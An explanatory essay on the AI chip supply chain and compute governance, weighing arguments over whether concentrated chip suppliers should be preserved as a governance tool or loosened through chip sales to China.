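# New AI chip suppliers, national chip programmes and the governance of compute

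## How AI chips are made and why compute could be governed

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Developers train and run the largest AI models on tens of thousands of these chips at once. The chips have depended on very few companies: one dominant designer, one main factory company, one maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and three makers of the memory. Many proposals for governing AI rely on this concentration, because it lets a government find out from a few suppliers who has the chips, or bar them from supplying certain buyers. But the number of suppliers is growing. Cloud companies design their own chips, start-ups sell new kinds, and China and other states pay for domestic chip industries. This raises the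 question of how governance that relies on a few suppliers would work when there are more.

Much depends on the stage of production that the newcomers enter, which is easiest to see by following one chip from start to finish.

### From design software to the cloud

Nvidia's engineers design a chip such as the B300, a GPU from the Blackwell generation, by describing what it must do in electronic design automation (EDA) software. The software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can manufacture. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of this software, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong's *EDA Market Primer* (2026). That makes it a chokepoint, a production stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny or monitor the output. The US government used this chokepoint in late May 2025, when it ordered the three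 firms to stop exporting to China, and lifted the order in early July after trade talks, as TechNode reported in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025).

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. It calls this strategy "fabless" in *Business*, the opening chapter of its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and hires other firms for every phase of manufacturing. AMD works in much the same way and sells to the same customers. Google and Amazon design custom chips, which are accelerators intended mainly for their own data centres. Huawei is the best-known designer in China.

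A chip designer without factories needs a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The B300's foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers and makes most of the world's chips with circuits this fine. The other foundry Nvidia names in its report is Samsung, of South Korea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *AI chip supply chain constraints* that the wafers go into production about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

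TSMC in turn depends on lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. These machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without EUV, but with a large loss of efficiency.

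A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so chipmakers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), close beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, more than double the 141 gigabytes in the earlier H200. By the end of 2025, memory had grown to about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components across the four leading American designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

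Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory stacks. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, and the memory must have arrived by then. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing.

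Most AI developers rent their computing hardware from hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest cloud providers outside China.

*Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 274 companies across North America, Europe and East Asia, even in a simplified map of the chain. Only certain stages have as few as one to three firms, and those are the stages policymakers have noticed.

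### The idea of governing compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, that power to pursue policy aims for AI. Governments were already doing some of this when the founding paper on the idea, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), appeared. Its nineteen authors came from universities, non-profits and industry, including several from OpenAI. The paper compares compute with the other inputs to AI models (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rates each on four properties. Compute scores high on all four, while no other input scores high on any.

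Compute is *detectable*. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. A facility that size needs permits and a power supply, and satellites can usually see it. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

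Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and two users cannot have the same computing time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once someone has published them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable* in a way that a research team's talent is not, because an inspector can count chips and a laboratory can measure how many operations per second each chip performs.

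The fourth property is *concentrated supply*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each dominated a stage of the supply chain, and a newcomer could not quickly add capacity at any of those stages. Sastry and colleagues called this property "a key factor enhancing" the other three, but allowed that it could change over time.

They derived three uses from the four properties. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. In a registry of AI chips, for example, makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a common ledger, and auditors could then trace a missing chip. The proposal explicitly relies on the concentration of chipmaking, because an untraced "ghost chip" would have to come from a factory outside the scheme, and hardly anyone can build such a factory.

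The second use, allocation, means steering computing power towards some actors and away from others. An example from *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) is the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot scheme that lends publicly owned compute to researchers in areas such as public health or clean energy.

The third use, enforcement, means making people comply with rules. Designers could, for example, limit each chip to high-speed connections with a small number of others, so that nobody could assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading model. No such chip existed in early 2024. The three uses were at very different stages of readiness. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of their example policies would be desirable.

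Efforts to deny access to AI chips were further along. On 7 October 2022 the US government barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and restricted China's access to the machinery and software needed to make comparable ones. It updated these export controls a year later and has revised them several times since. They are the largest experiment so far in using the chip supply chain as a policy tool.

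### What more suppliers would change

New suppliers attack one of the four properties directly, which is concentration. They reach two of the others only by way of it.

Excludability is the clearer case. A chip's owner can cut off a user no matter how many chipmakers there are, but a government trying to keep a buyer from getting chips can bind only the suppliers that obey it. Its refusal is enough when there is only one supplier. If there is a second, the buyer can go there instead, unless the government can restrict that supplier too.

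Large AI clusters can still be detected in some ways when their chips come from new suppliers. A 25-megawatt cluster draws 25 megawatts whoever designed the processors, and satellite images will show the same building. But governments lose the ability to find clusters by tracing the sales records of a few firms. This loss matters most when owners are trying to hide their clusters.

Sastry and colleagues list quantifiability among the properties that concentration strengthens, but Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the same work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, mentions only detectability and excludability. The summary seems more accurate, because an engineer can measure an unfamiliar chip as well as a familiar one. A national or worldwide total does get harder to compile when some makers publish no figures, but the missing figures don't make the chips themselves less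 quantifiable.

Some threats to compute governance would remain even if one company supplied every AI chip. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as a model like GPT-4.

### Counting suppliers

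Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier has an index of 100², or 10,000. If two rivals enter and the three chip designers end up with 60, 20 and 20 per cent of sales, the index falls to 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. But if all three send their designs to the same foundry, the index at the foundry stage is still 10,000. A single figure for "the AI chip market" can therefore hide the designers' shared dependence on one foundry, which is what matters most for governance.

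The index also needs a common unit for measuring shares, because chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

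The choice of unit can change the HHI a good deal. If one firm sold a million TPUv7s and another a million H100s, each would have half the chips and the HHI would be 5,000. In H100-equivalents, the first firm would have about 70 per cent of the total and the HHI would be close to 5,800.

The unit compares only specifications on paper. Slow memory, poor networking or immature software can keep a chip well below its peak performance, and this is likely to affect new designs more than established ones. The sales figures are estimates, and the top of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the bottom. Nvidia's figures are the most certain and Amazon's the least.

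### A new designer or a new supply chain

The invented market with three designers and one foundry resembles the real one. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete, but TSMC makes the processors for all four, using closely related generations of its technology, and packages them with memory from the same three makers. Epoch AI estimates that these four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025.

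A new chip designer therefore usually adds a firm at the design stage but relies on the same suppliers as its competitors for the other stages. While those suppliers are short of capacity, the newcomer may not even increase the total number of chips. All three memory makers were effectively sold out in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027, so a newcomer's order mostly displaces someone else's. Each new designer also makes regulation harder by adding a firm to register, license or persuade, especially under a scheme that needs every designer to build the same feature into its chips. But a rule that binds TSMC or the memory makers also binds the newcomer.

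An independent supply chain can make AI chips in volume without inputs that the United States and its allies control. Rules applied at TSMC would not affect it. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that export controls could encourage one, because denying chips to China gives Chinese firms a stronger economic reason to build "a wholly separate supply chain". They thought this would be extremely difficult. If it succeeded, it would reduce the ability to govern AI through compute.

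The definition is hard to meet, because one dependent stage makes the whole chain dependent. Between 2019 and 2024 Chinese toolmakers gained market share in the machines that polish, etch and clean wafers and deposit material on them, according to ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, but lithography was still a critical constraint. Memory has been another constraint. In December 2024 alone Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, before new American controls ended that trade. A Chinese accelerator that used one of those stacks depended on a South Korean supplier, even though a Chinese firm designed it and a Chinese foundry perhaps made it.

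A new foundry in an allied country such as Japan or Germany makes the world less dependent on Taiwan and gives customers an alternative if TSMC has no spare capacity. If the foundry uses ASML's machines, governments that can block the supply of those machines, or of their parts and servicing, can still influence what it makes and for whom.

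## The case for governing AI through its chip suppliers

ASML's machines give governments influence over foreign chip factories only while nobody else can make such machines. Supporters of compute governance disagree about how long that will be. Some expect the chokepoints to last for the foreseeable future because the supply chain is hard to copy. Others think the supply chain could become less concentrated and that governments should try to keep it concentrated while they can.

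### Why the chokepoints might last

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members withhold nuclear material from countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Members of the new agreement would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that follow the safety rules of an international AI agency. A country that had stockpiled chips beforehand would still feel pressure to comply, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

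The scheme needs a supply chain that a few governments can close, and here Belfield compares chips with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls a list of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. These few companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the scheme. (The nuclear figures are hard to check, because he credits them to "Doyle 2019", which is missing from his reference list.)

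*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", on the grounds that the amount of compute determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

A government can use the number of manufacturers to see how many companies it must control today, but not to judge how easily a new one could appear. The comparison also implies, though its users do not draw this conclusion, that if controls can work for a product with dozens of makers, controls on AI chips could survive some new suppliers, provided that the newcomers' governments joined the scheme.

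Belfield argues from history and profits that few new makers will appear. Companies built the supply chain over decades, at a cost of trillions of dollars. Several of them have near-monopolies and high margins, which ought to attract competitors. Competitors have tried and failed to end those near-monopolies, so he concludes that the barriers to entry must be very high.

Applied to new chip suppliers, the reasoning goes like this:

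1. A new chip designer has nothing to sell until a factory makes its chip.
2. The few factories, packaging lines and memory makers it could use already serve its competitors.
3. A government that can set rules for those factories can therefore reach every designer, however many there are.
4. A state that wants to escape the rules has to copy the factories, together with the machines and materials they need.
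5. Copying them takes so long that the rules will work for many years.

The second step has good support. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for each layer of the AI industry. The index is 10,000 for leading-edge lithography, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, but only 1,410 for cloud computing. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

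The third step is partly political, because a Dutch company's monopoly helps Washington only if the Dutch government cooperates. Belfield thinks Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate with American export controls because they share concerns about China and value their alliances with the United States. Those motives could weaken even if the technology stayed the same.

China provides the main test of the last two steps, since it has spent heavily on copying the chain. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China moved from prototypes to production of its own immersion machines for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China makes only about five lithography machines a year, against 130 for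 ASML, and its EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gave an estimate of three to five years until mass production.

Most forecasts agree that copying is slow. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before 2030, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. But an essay in American Affairs (2026) says China's ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has already begun, and predicts that it will dramatically affect the world's technology industry by the end of the decade.

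Even the forecasts that favour Belfield predict only a delay in Chinese self-sufficiency. He puts it "years if not decades away", which is a wide range. A ten-year delay might leave plenty of time to negotiate a treaty, but it would be too short if the treaty had to keep working for thirty years.

### Concentration as an asset that governments can lose

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is less willing to count on the delay. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers argue that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they came to believe this later, so his argument does not require them to believe it now.

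He wants to keep possible the regime that his colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the proposed limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Members would track new chips from the factory to those data centres, restrict research that makes small training runs more powerful, and check one another's compliance.

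Barnett lists fifteen developments that could put such a regime out of reach. Two of them concern where the chips are.

One difficulty is that governments can no longer find all the chips that already exist. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, states that expect a ban may hoard chips in advance, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Even if only a small share of chips is missing, the absolute number could be enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026. If 1 per cent of that disappeared, the equivalent of 230,000 H100s would be missing, and Barnett estimates that training a frontier model requires 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs.

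The other is that governments can no longer track new chips as they are made. At present, inspectors would have to watch only a few factories and a few suppliers of memory and lithography machines. If production spread to more places, chips could be made without any of them. Barnett also mentions a more speculative possibility, a new manufacturing method that doesn't need today's enormous factories, but he thinks it unlikely in the near term. New chip designers that use TSMC would not prevent governments from tracking chips, so he and Belfield should agree on this point.

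Barnett rates both developments as "difficult" to reverse, on a scale of "reversible", "difficult" and "almost impossible". In the text he goes further about existing chips, writing that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". He considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. By his account, new factories are therefore the less urgent of the two hardware problems.

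He nevertheless calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". He argues that governments should use export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more states, or at least allow it only into countries likely to comply with a future verification regime. He would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. He would also have designers build location reporting into new chips.

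The notes to If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, make the case for stricter rules on chipmaking equipment than on chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for many. A country could join the treaty, build a supply chain with other members' equipment, and then withdraw. The draft therefore includes a presumption that members may buy chips from each other, but no such presumption for equipment.

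Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that acts on chokepoints in the supply chain. They too think the chance to act is limited, and that the opportunity to build it could pass within a few years. Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warn that a governance scheme which ignores the possibility that chip supply will become less concentrated "is building on a foundation it cannot control".

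### Does concentration need defending?

In theory, the two positions differ here over what governments should do first. Governments can take their time designing institutions if the chokepoints will last without protection, but should start by protecting the chokepoints if they could disappear.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Belfield wrote with export controls already in force and expected the United States and its allies to strengthen them. The controls may be a large part of why the chokepoints have held. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), American and allied restrictions on equipment have left SMIC, China's leading foundry, stuck at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. If that is right, China's slow progress supports both Belfield's forecast and Barnett's policy, but it cannot show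 how long the chokepoints would last without the controls.

### Slowing a rival or preparing an agreement

A deeper difference is what the chokepoints are for. A Council on Foreign Relations article describes the goal of the American chip controls as maximising "the United States' AI advantage over China". This goal can be met without inspectors or a treaty, because the controls succeed if China has much less computing power than the United States. The article forecasts that Huawei will produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

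Barnett wants a concentrated supply chain so that rivals can check each other. An American lead alone does not achieve this, because other countries would keep developing AI while the United States held back. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Export controls can, up to a point, support both international and national governance of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that they reduce the number of governments with large stocks of chips, and so the number that must consent to a verified agreement. It also acknowledges that an agreement might be unnecessary for a while if export controls and very good security kept the United States ahead, because the country could then govern the most advanced AI through its own laws.

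The purposes conflict over China. The Council on Foreign Relations wants to slow China down. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition with China as one of its two founders, and export controls that fall mainly on states that stay outside. Belfield wants international institutions, but expects the first of them to consist of American allies without China. He argues that his agreement would at least let China regain access to the chips it cannot buy now, if it could prove that it was complying with the rules.

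The aim of slowing China conflicts with the aim of counting the world's chips when governments decide whether to sell China chips. The Council on Foreign Relations opposes selling Nvidia's H200 to China, because three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Supporters of a verified agreement could accept such sales if China admitted inspectors, just as the draft treaty accepts sales to its members. They also have a reason to hesitate over refusing sales, because withholding chips, as Belfield concedes, encourages smuggling and domestic supply chains. A small and inefficient Chinese chip industry is a tolerable side effect for those who want to slow China, but it is a problem for those who want to count the world's chips, because outsiders cannot inspect its factories without China's permission.

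There is much less to argue about with chipmaking equipment, because people who want to slow China and people who want to verify an agreement can both support withholding lithography machines from a government that refuses inspection.

### Acting before the threshold is visible

Barnett admits that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or know before a model is trained what it will be able to do. People may discover only afterwards that the world has passed a point of no return. He therefore concludes that governments should act early.

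Developments after that point would be hard to reverse. A model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a few, and its developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes the task harder, because more chips spread and governments have more time to build secret facilities.

A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify restrictions at any time. Nobody could see the threshold in 2016 either, and perhaps nobody will be able to in 2036. If the absence of a warning is a reason to act, no evidence about chip factories could show that it is too soon to act, and the argument gives no guidance on how much to restrict.

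The best reply is that a government that restricts too early loses some trade but can lift the restriction, while one that restricts too late may be unable to recover what it has lost. Barnett adds that his measures would cost relatively little today and would not halt AI development.

This reply also limits the argument. Let *p* be the chance that one more year of waiting destroys the option of restraint, *V* the value of having that option, and *c* the cost of a year's restrictions. Early action is worthwhile if *pV* is greater than *c*. The cost should include the harm that concentration does to buyers and to countries without suppliers of their own. If the chance is 2 per cent and the cost is $10 billion, the option must be worth more than $500 billion. A government that fears extinction will value it at far more than that, while one that never expects to need restraint will put the value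 near zero. The chance was presumably much smaller in 2016, when there were far fewer AI chips to lose track of. So the argument does not justify every restriction in every year, and it depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

Reversibility is a stronger defence of some measures than of others. A government can close a chip registry with few lasting effects. It can also lift a ban on exporting lithography machines, but any Chinese toolmakers that grew while their customers could not buy from ASML will still be there. Barnett's case for equipment controls omits this risk. The risk may be worth taking, since the controls also deprive Chinese factories of the best machines, but restricting too early could also do lasting damage.

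The claim that there will be no warning is also weaker for factories than for AI models. Barnett himself observes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, and journalists already report on China's prototype lithography machines. Governments would probably see an independent supply chain coming, but they might still be unable to do much about it, particularly if their companies had already sold the machines and they could only cut off parts and servicing.

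### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Do new chip designers still depend on the same foundry, memory makers and packaging lines as Nvidia?
- How long would China or another state need to make competitive chips in volume without allied equipment, and how much of that time is due to export controls?
- Does withholding chips speed up an independent supply chain more than withholding equipment slows it down?
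- Will the governments that host the chokepoints keep enforcing the same rules, and would new producing countries join them?
- How many advanced chips are already missing from any reliable record, and how fast is the number growing?
- How much computing power outside the controls would be enough to train a dangerous model? Better algorithms keep lowering the figure, by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year in the estimates that Barnett cites.

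## The case against relying on a few suppliers

Critics object to this strategy for two almost opposite reasons. Nvidia and several Trump administration officials argue that refusing to sell chips creates suppliers the United States cannot control, so selling would preserve more American influence. Advocates of competition and national sovereignty object to the concentration of supply itself, and would object more the longer it lasted.

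### How refusing to sell could create a rival

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US export controls a failure in May 2025. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reported that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since early 2021, and that Huang told reporters the controls had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. A year later he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). He made his argument about the controls at greatest length on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026.

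Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips, which were better and easier to program because so many engineers knew CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei had to beat Nvidia to win an order. Once US export controls shut Nvidia out, Huawei only had to offer the best chip that a Chinese company could get. The Chinese government had long wanted to depend less on American technology, but many firms had not cared much. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the controls helped align those firms with the government's goal.

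The new orders help suppliers improve their chips and software. The share of defective chips usually falls as a factory makes more of them, and software improves as more developers use it. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, was still much harder to use in mid-2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published at that time, described Huawei's reported work on translation software that would let models made for CUDA run on its Ascend chips while CANN matured. Huawei had done something similar with its phones, which ran Android apps until the company was ready to drop Android in 2024.

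The last step is export. Huang says China contributes more open models (those whose weights anyone can download) than any other country. If developers tune those models for Huawei's chips, a buyer in India or Africa who wants to run them has a reason to buy the chips. The world would then have a large exporter that could supply anyone the United States refused, and the United States could not make it report its sales.

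David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, predicts in a video on Dailymotion that countries refused American chips will "turn to China and adopt the Chinese tech stack". He would say the United States had won the AI race if American technology had 80 per cent of the global market in five years' time, and lost it if Huawei chips and DeepSeek models had that share. He says the United States has already lost in this way with 5G mobile networks.

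Both men accept some limits on sales to China. Huang wants American customers to get the newest chips first and to have more of them. Sacks would withhold the best chips but sell older ones to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argues that losing this revenue slows Huawei's technological progress (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said more bluntly that the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack".

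Rhodium Group calls this policy a sliding scale because Washington would permit the sale of better chips as Huawei's own chips improved. Rhodium expected the administration to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment, which hold back Huawei's factories. The sellers therefore have little disagreement with Belfield or Barnett about equipment.

Nvidia has much to gain from the argument. Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity for 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026).

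However, some people who do not sell chips agree with him. They include the computer engineer Rakesh Kumar, who made the case in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), and Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller sees commercial motives on the other side too, among American AI companies that want protection from foreign competitors. He also argues that the controls can work only if they keep spreading to more of the digital economy. In November 2026, for instance, the US government extended them to Chinese developers who rent American chips in overseas data centres.

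Mueller compares the controls with American restrictions on cryptography in the 1990s, which the government relaxed after businesses and civil society revolted. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can copy cryptographic software, whereas a smuggler has to obtain each chip.

### Would selling slow China down?

China adopted a national policy for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main US export controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) notes. The controls therefore did not create China's ambition to develop the industry, but they may have sped up its efforts, and the argument depends only on that effect.

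A more damaging objection is that selling Nvidia chips to China might not slow its work on its own chips. Under a sliding scale, each improvement in Huawei's chips obliges Washington to allow sales of a better Nvidia chip, which Rhodium Group observes gives Beijing an extra reason to support Huawei. Chinese companies also remember the last ban and will hedge against another. Threatening to cut off supplies would weaken the influence that the sellers hope to keep, because it gives buyers a reason to find another supplier.

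Beijing can also tell companies what to buy. Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically bar Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export controls. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* forecasts that imports will not significantly affect Chinese chip production. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry.

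Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold freely in China, yet strong Chinese competitors still emerged. Tesla may even have helped its rivals by building up Chinese suppliers that now serve them, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Huang replied that people switch car brands easily but seldom switch computing platforms. Patel noted that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said this takes a lot of work, which is true, but a large developer has the engineers to do it. Lock-in is probably strongest among small buyers with few engineers, so it may matter more in the countries Sacks worries about than among China's big AI companies.

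Patel mainly objected that more chips would let Chinese developers train better models and run more copies of them. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in software. Anthropic held it back while American firms fixed their software, but with more chips, a Chinese company might have built such a model first. Huang answered that China already has enough computing power, because it has plenty of electricity and can link larger numbers of older chips.

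Patel then asked how having better chips could help Nvidia win in China if China could do the same things without them. Huang said that buyers with no better choice take what they can get. That explains why Huawei has customers, but the effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or of chips. If Huawei has spare factory capacity, each Nvidia chip takes an order from it and adds little to China's total computing power. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it loses no orders, and the Nvidia chip's full power is added to the total.

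Huawei seems to be short of chips. Epoch AI forecasts low output for the company, and in 2025 critics of the H20 sales argued that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand. But competition could force Huawei to cut its prices, so Krishnan's point about revenue still has some merit.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effect of each policy. In the looser scenario, Chinese developers rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington stops smuggling, polices remote access and withdraws the licences for the H200. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

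| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 17 | 5 |

Huang's argument implies that strict controls move China from the slow column to the fast one. If they do so completely, and looser controls would have kept China in the slow column, the American lead in 2030 is five to one under either policy. If policy affects Chinese production any less than that, strict controls leave the larger lead in 2030. They also leave a larger lead before then, at 12 to one in 2027 compared with seven to one under looser controls.

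Those who favour selling therefore need to look beyond 2030 or use a different measure. In the scenario that best supports their argument, strict controls leave China with a much stronger chip industry in the decade after 2030. The estimates also leave out sales to the rest of the world, which matter most to Sacks.

Other analysts also disagree about the time horizon. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, also expects delay rather than a permanent block, but considers the delay worthwhile. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) supported looser controls on the grounds that AI progress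 had plateaued. That premise has not held up. By December, people in Washington were arguing about how soon AI systems might build their successors without human help. Anyone who expects this within a few years should care more about America's lead in 2027 than about Huawei's exports in 2035.

### Concentration as a harm in itself

Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). People who distrust concentrated power object to that outcome, whether Washington achieves it by selling chips or by withholding them.

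Vipra and Myers West made an early version of this case in 2023, describing the supply chain for computing power as profoundly monopolised at key points. Akimitsu, who cites them, argues that public debate focuses on the wrong part of the industry. The use of leading AI models is spread across about a dozen providers, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (a measure of market concentration) near 1,150, far below his figures for lithography and packaging. Competition authorities can do little about those two stages, because the companies are abroad or state-controlled.

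One harm is high prices. When a supply chain contains several monopolists, each adds its own margin, and the final product costs more than if one company owned the whole chain. Akimitsu considers lost supply the greater danger, because most inputs from far up the chain are a small part of the final cost. Memory is an exception, because it makes up so much of the cost of a chip's components that buyers feel a rise in its price.

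The damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake spread through suppliers and customers to the whole economy. Research that Akimitsu cites on other natural disasters found the largest losses where customers could not easily replace the missing input. The chips TSMC makes are also hard to replace. New chip designers give buyers some protection against a failure at Nvidia, but none against an earthquake or blockade that stops TSMC.

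American officials recognise the harm in depending on China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress, warned that Beijing could exploit American dependence on Chinese supply chains through targeted controls or larger embargoes. Chinese officials can make the same complaint about American chips. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and promised to license it again in July, and Lutnick suggested that it reversed course in return for rare-earth magnets. A country that relies on American chips may therefore lose access to them because of trade disputes as well as safety rules.

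Most countries have few alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 30 countries that host public cloud centres with GPUs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Elsewhere, organisations often have to run limited models on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. Gomes warns that if governments restrict access further without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

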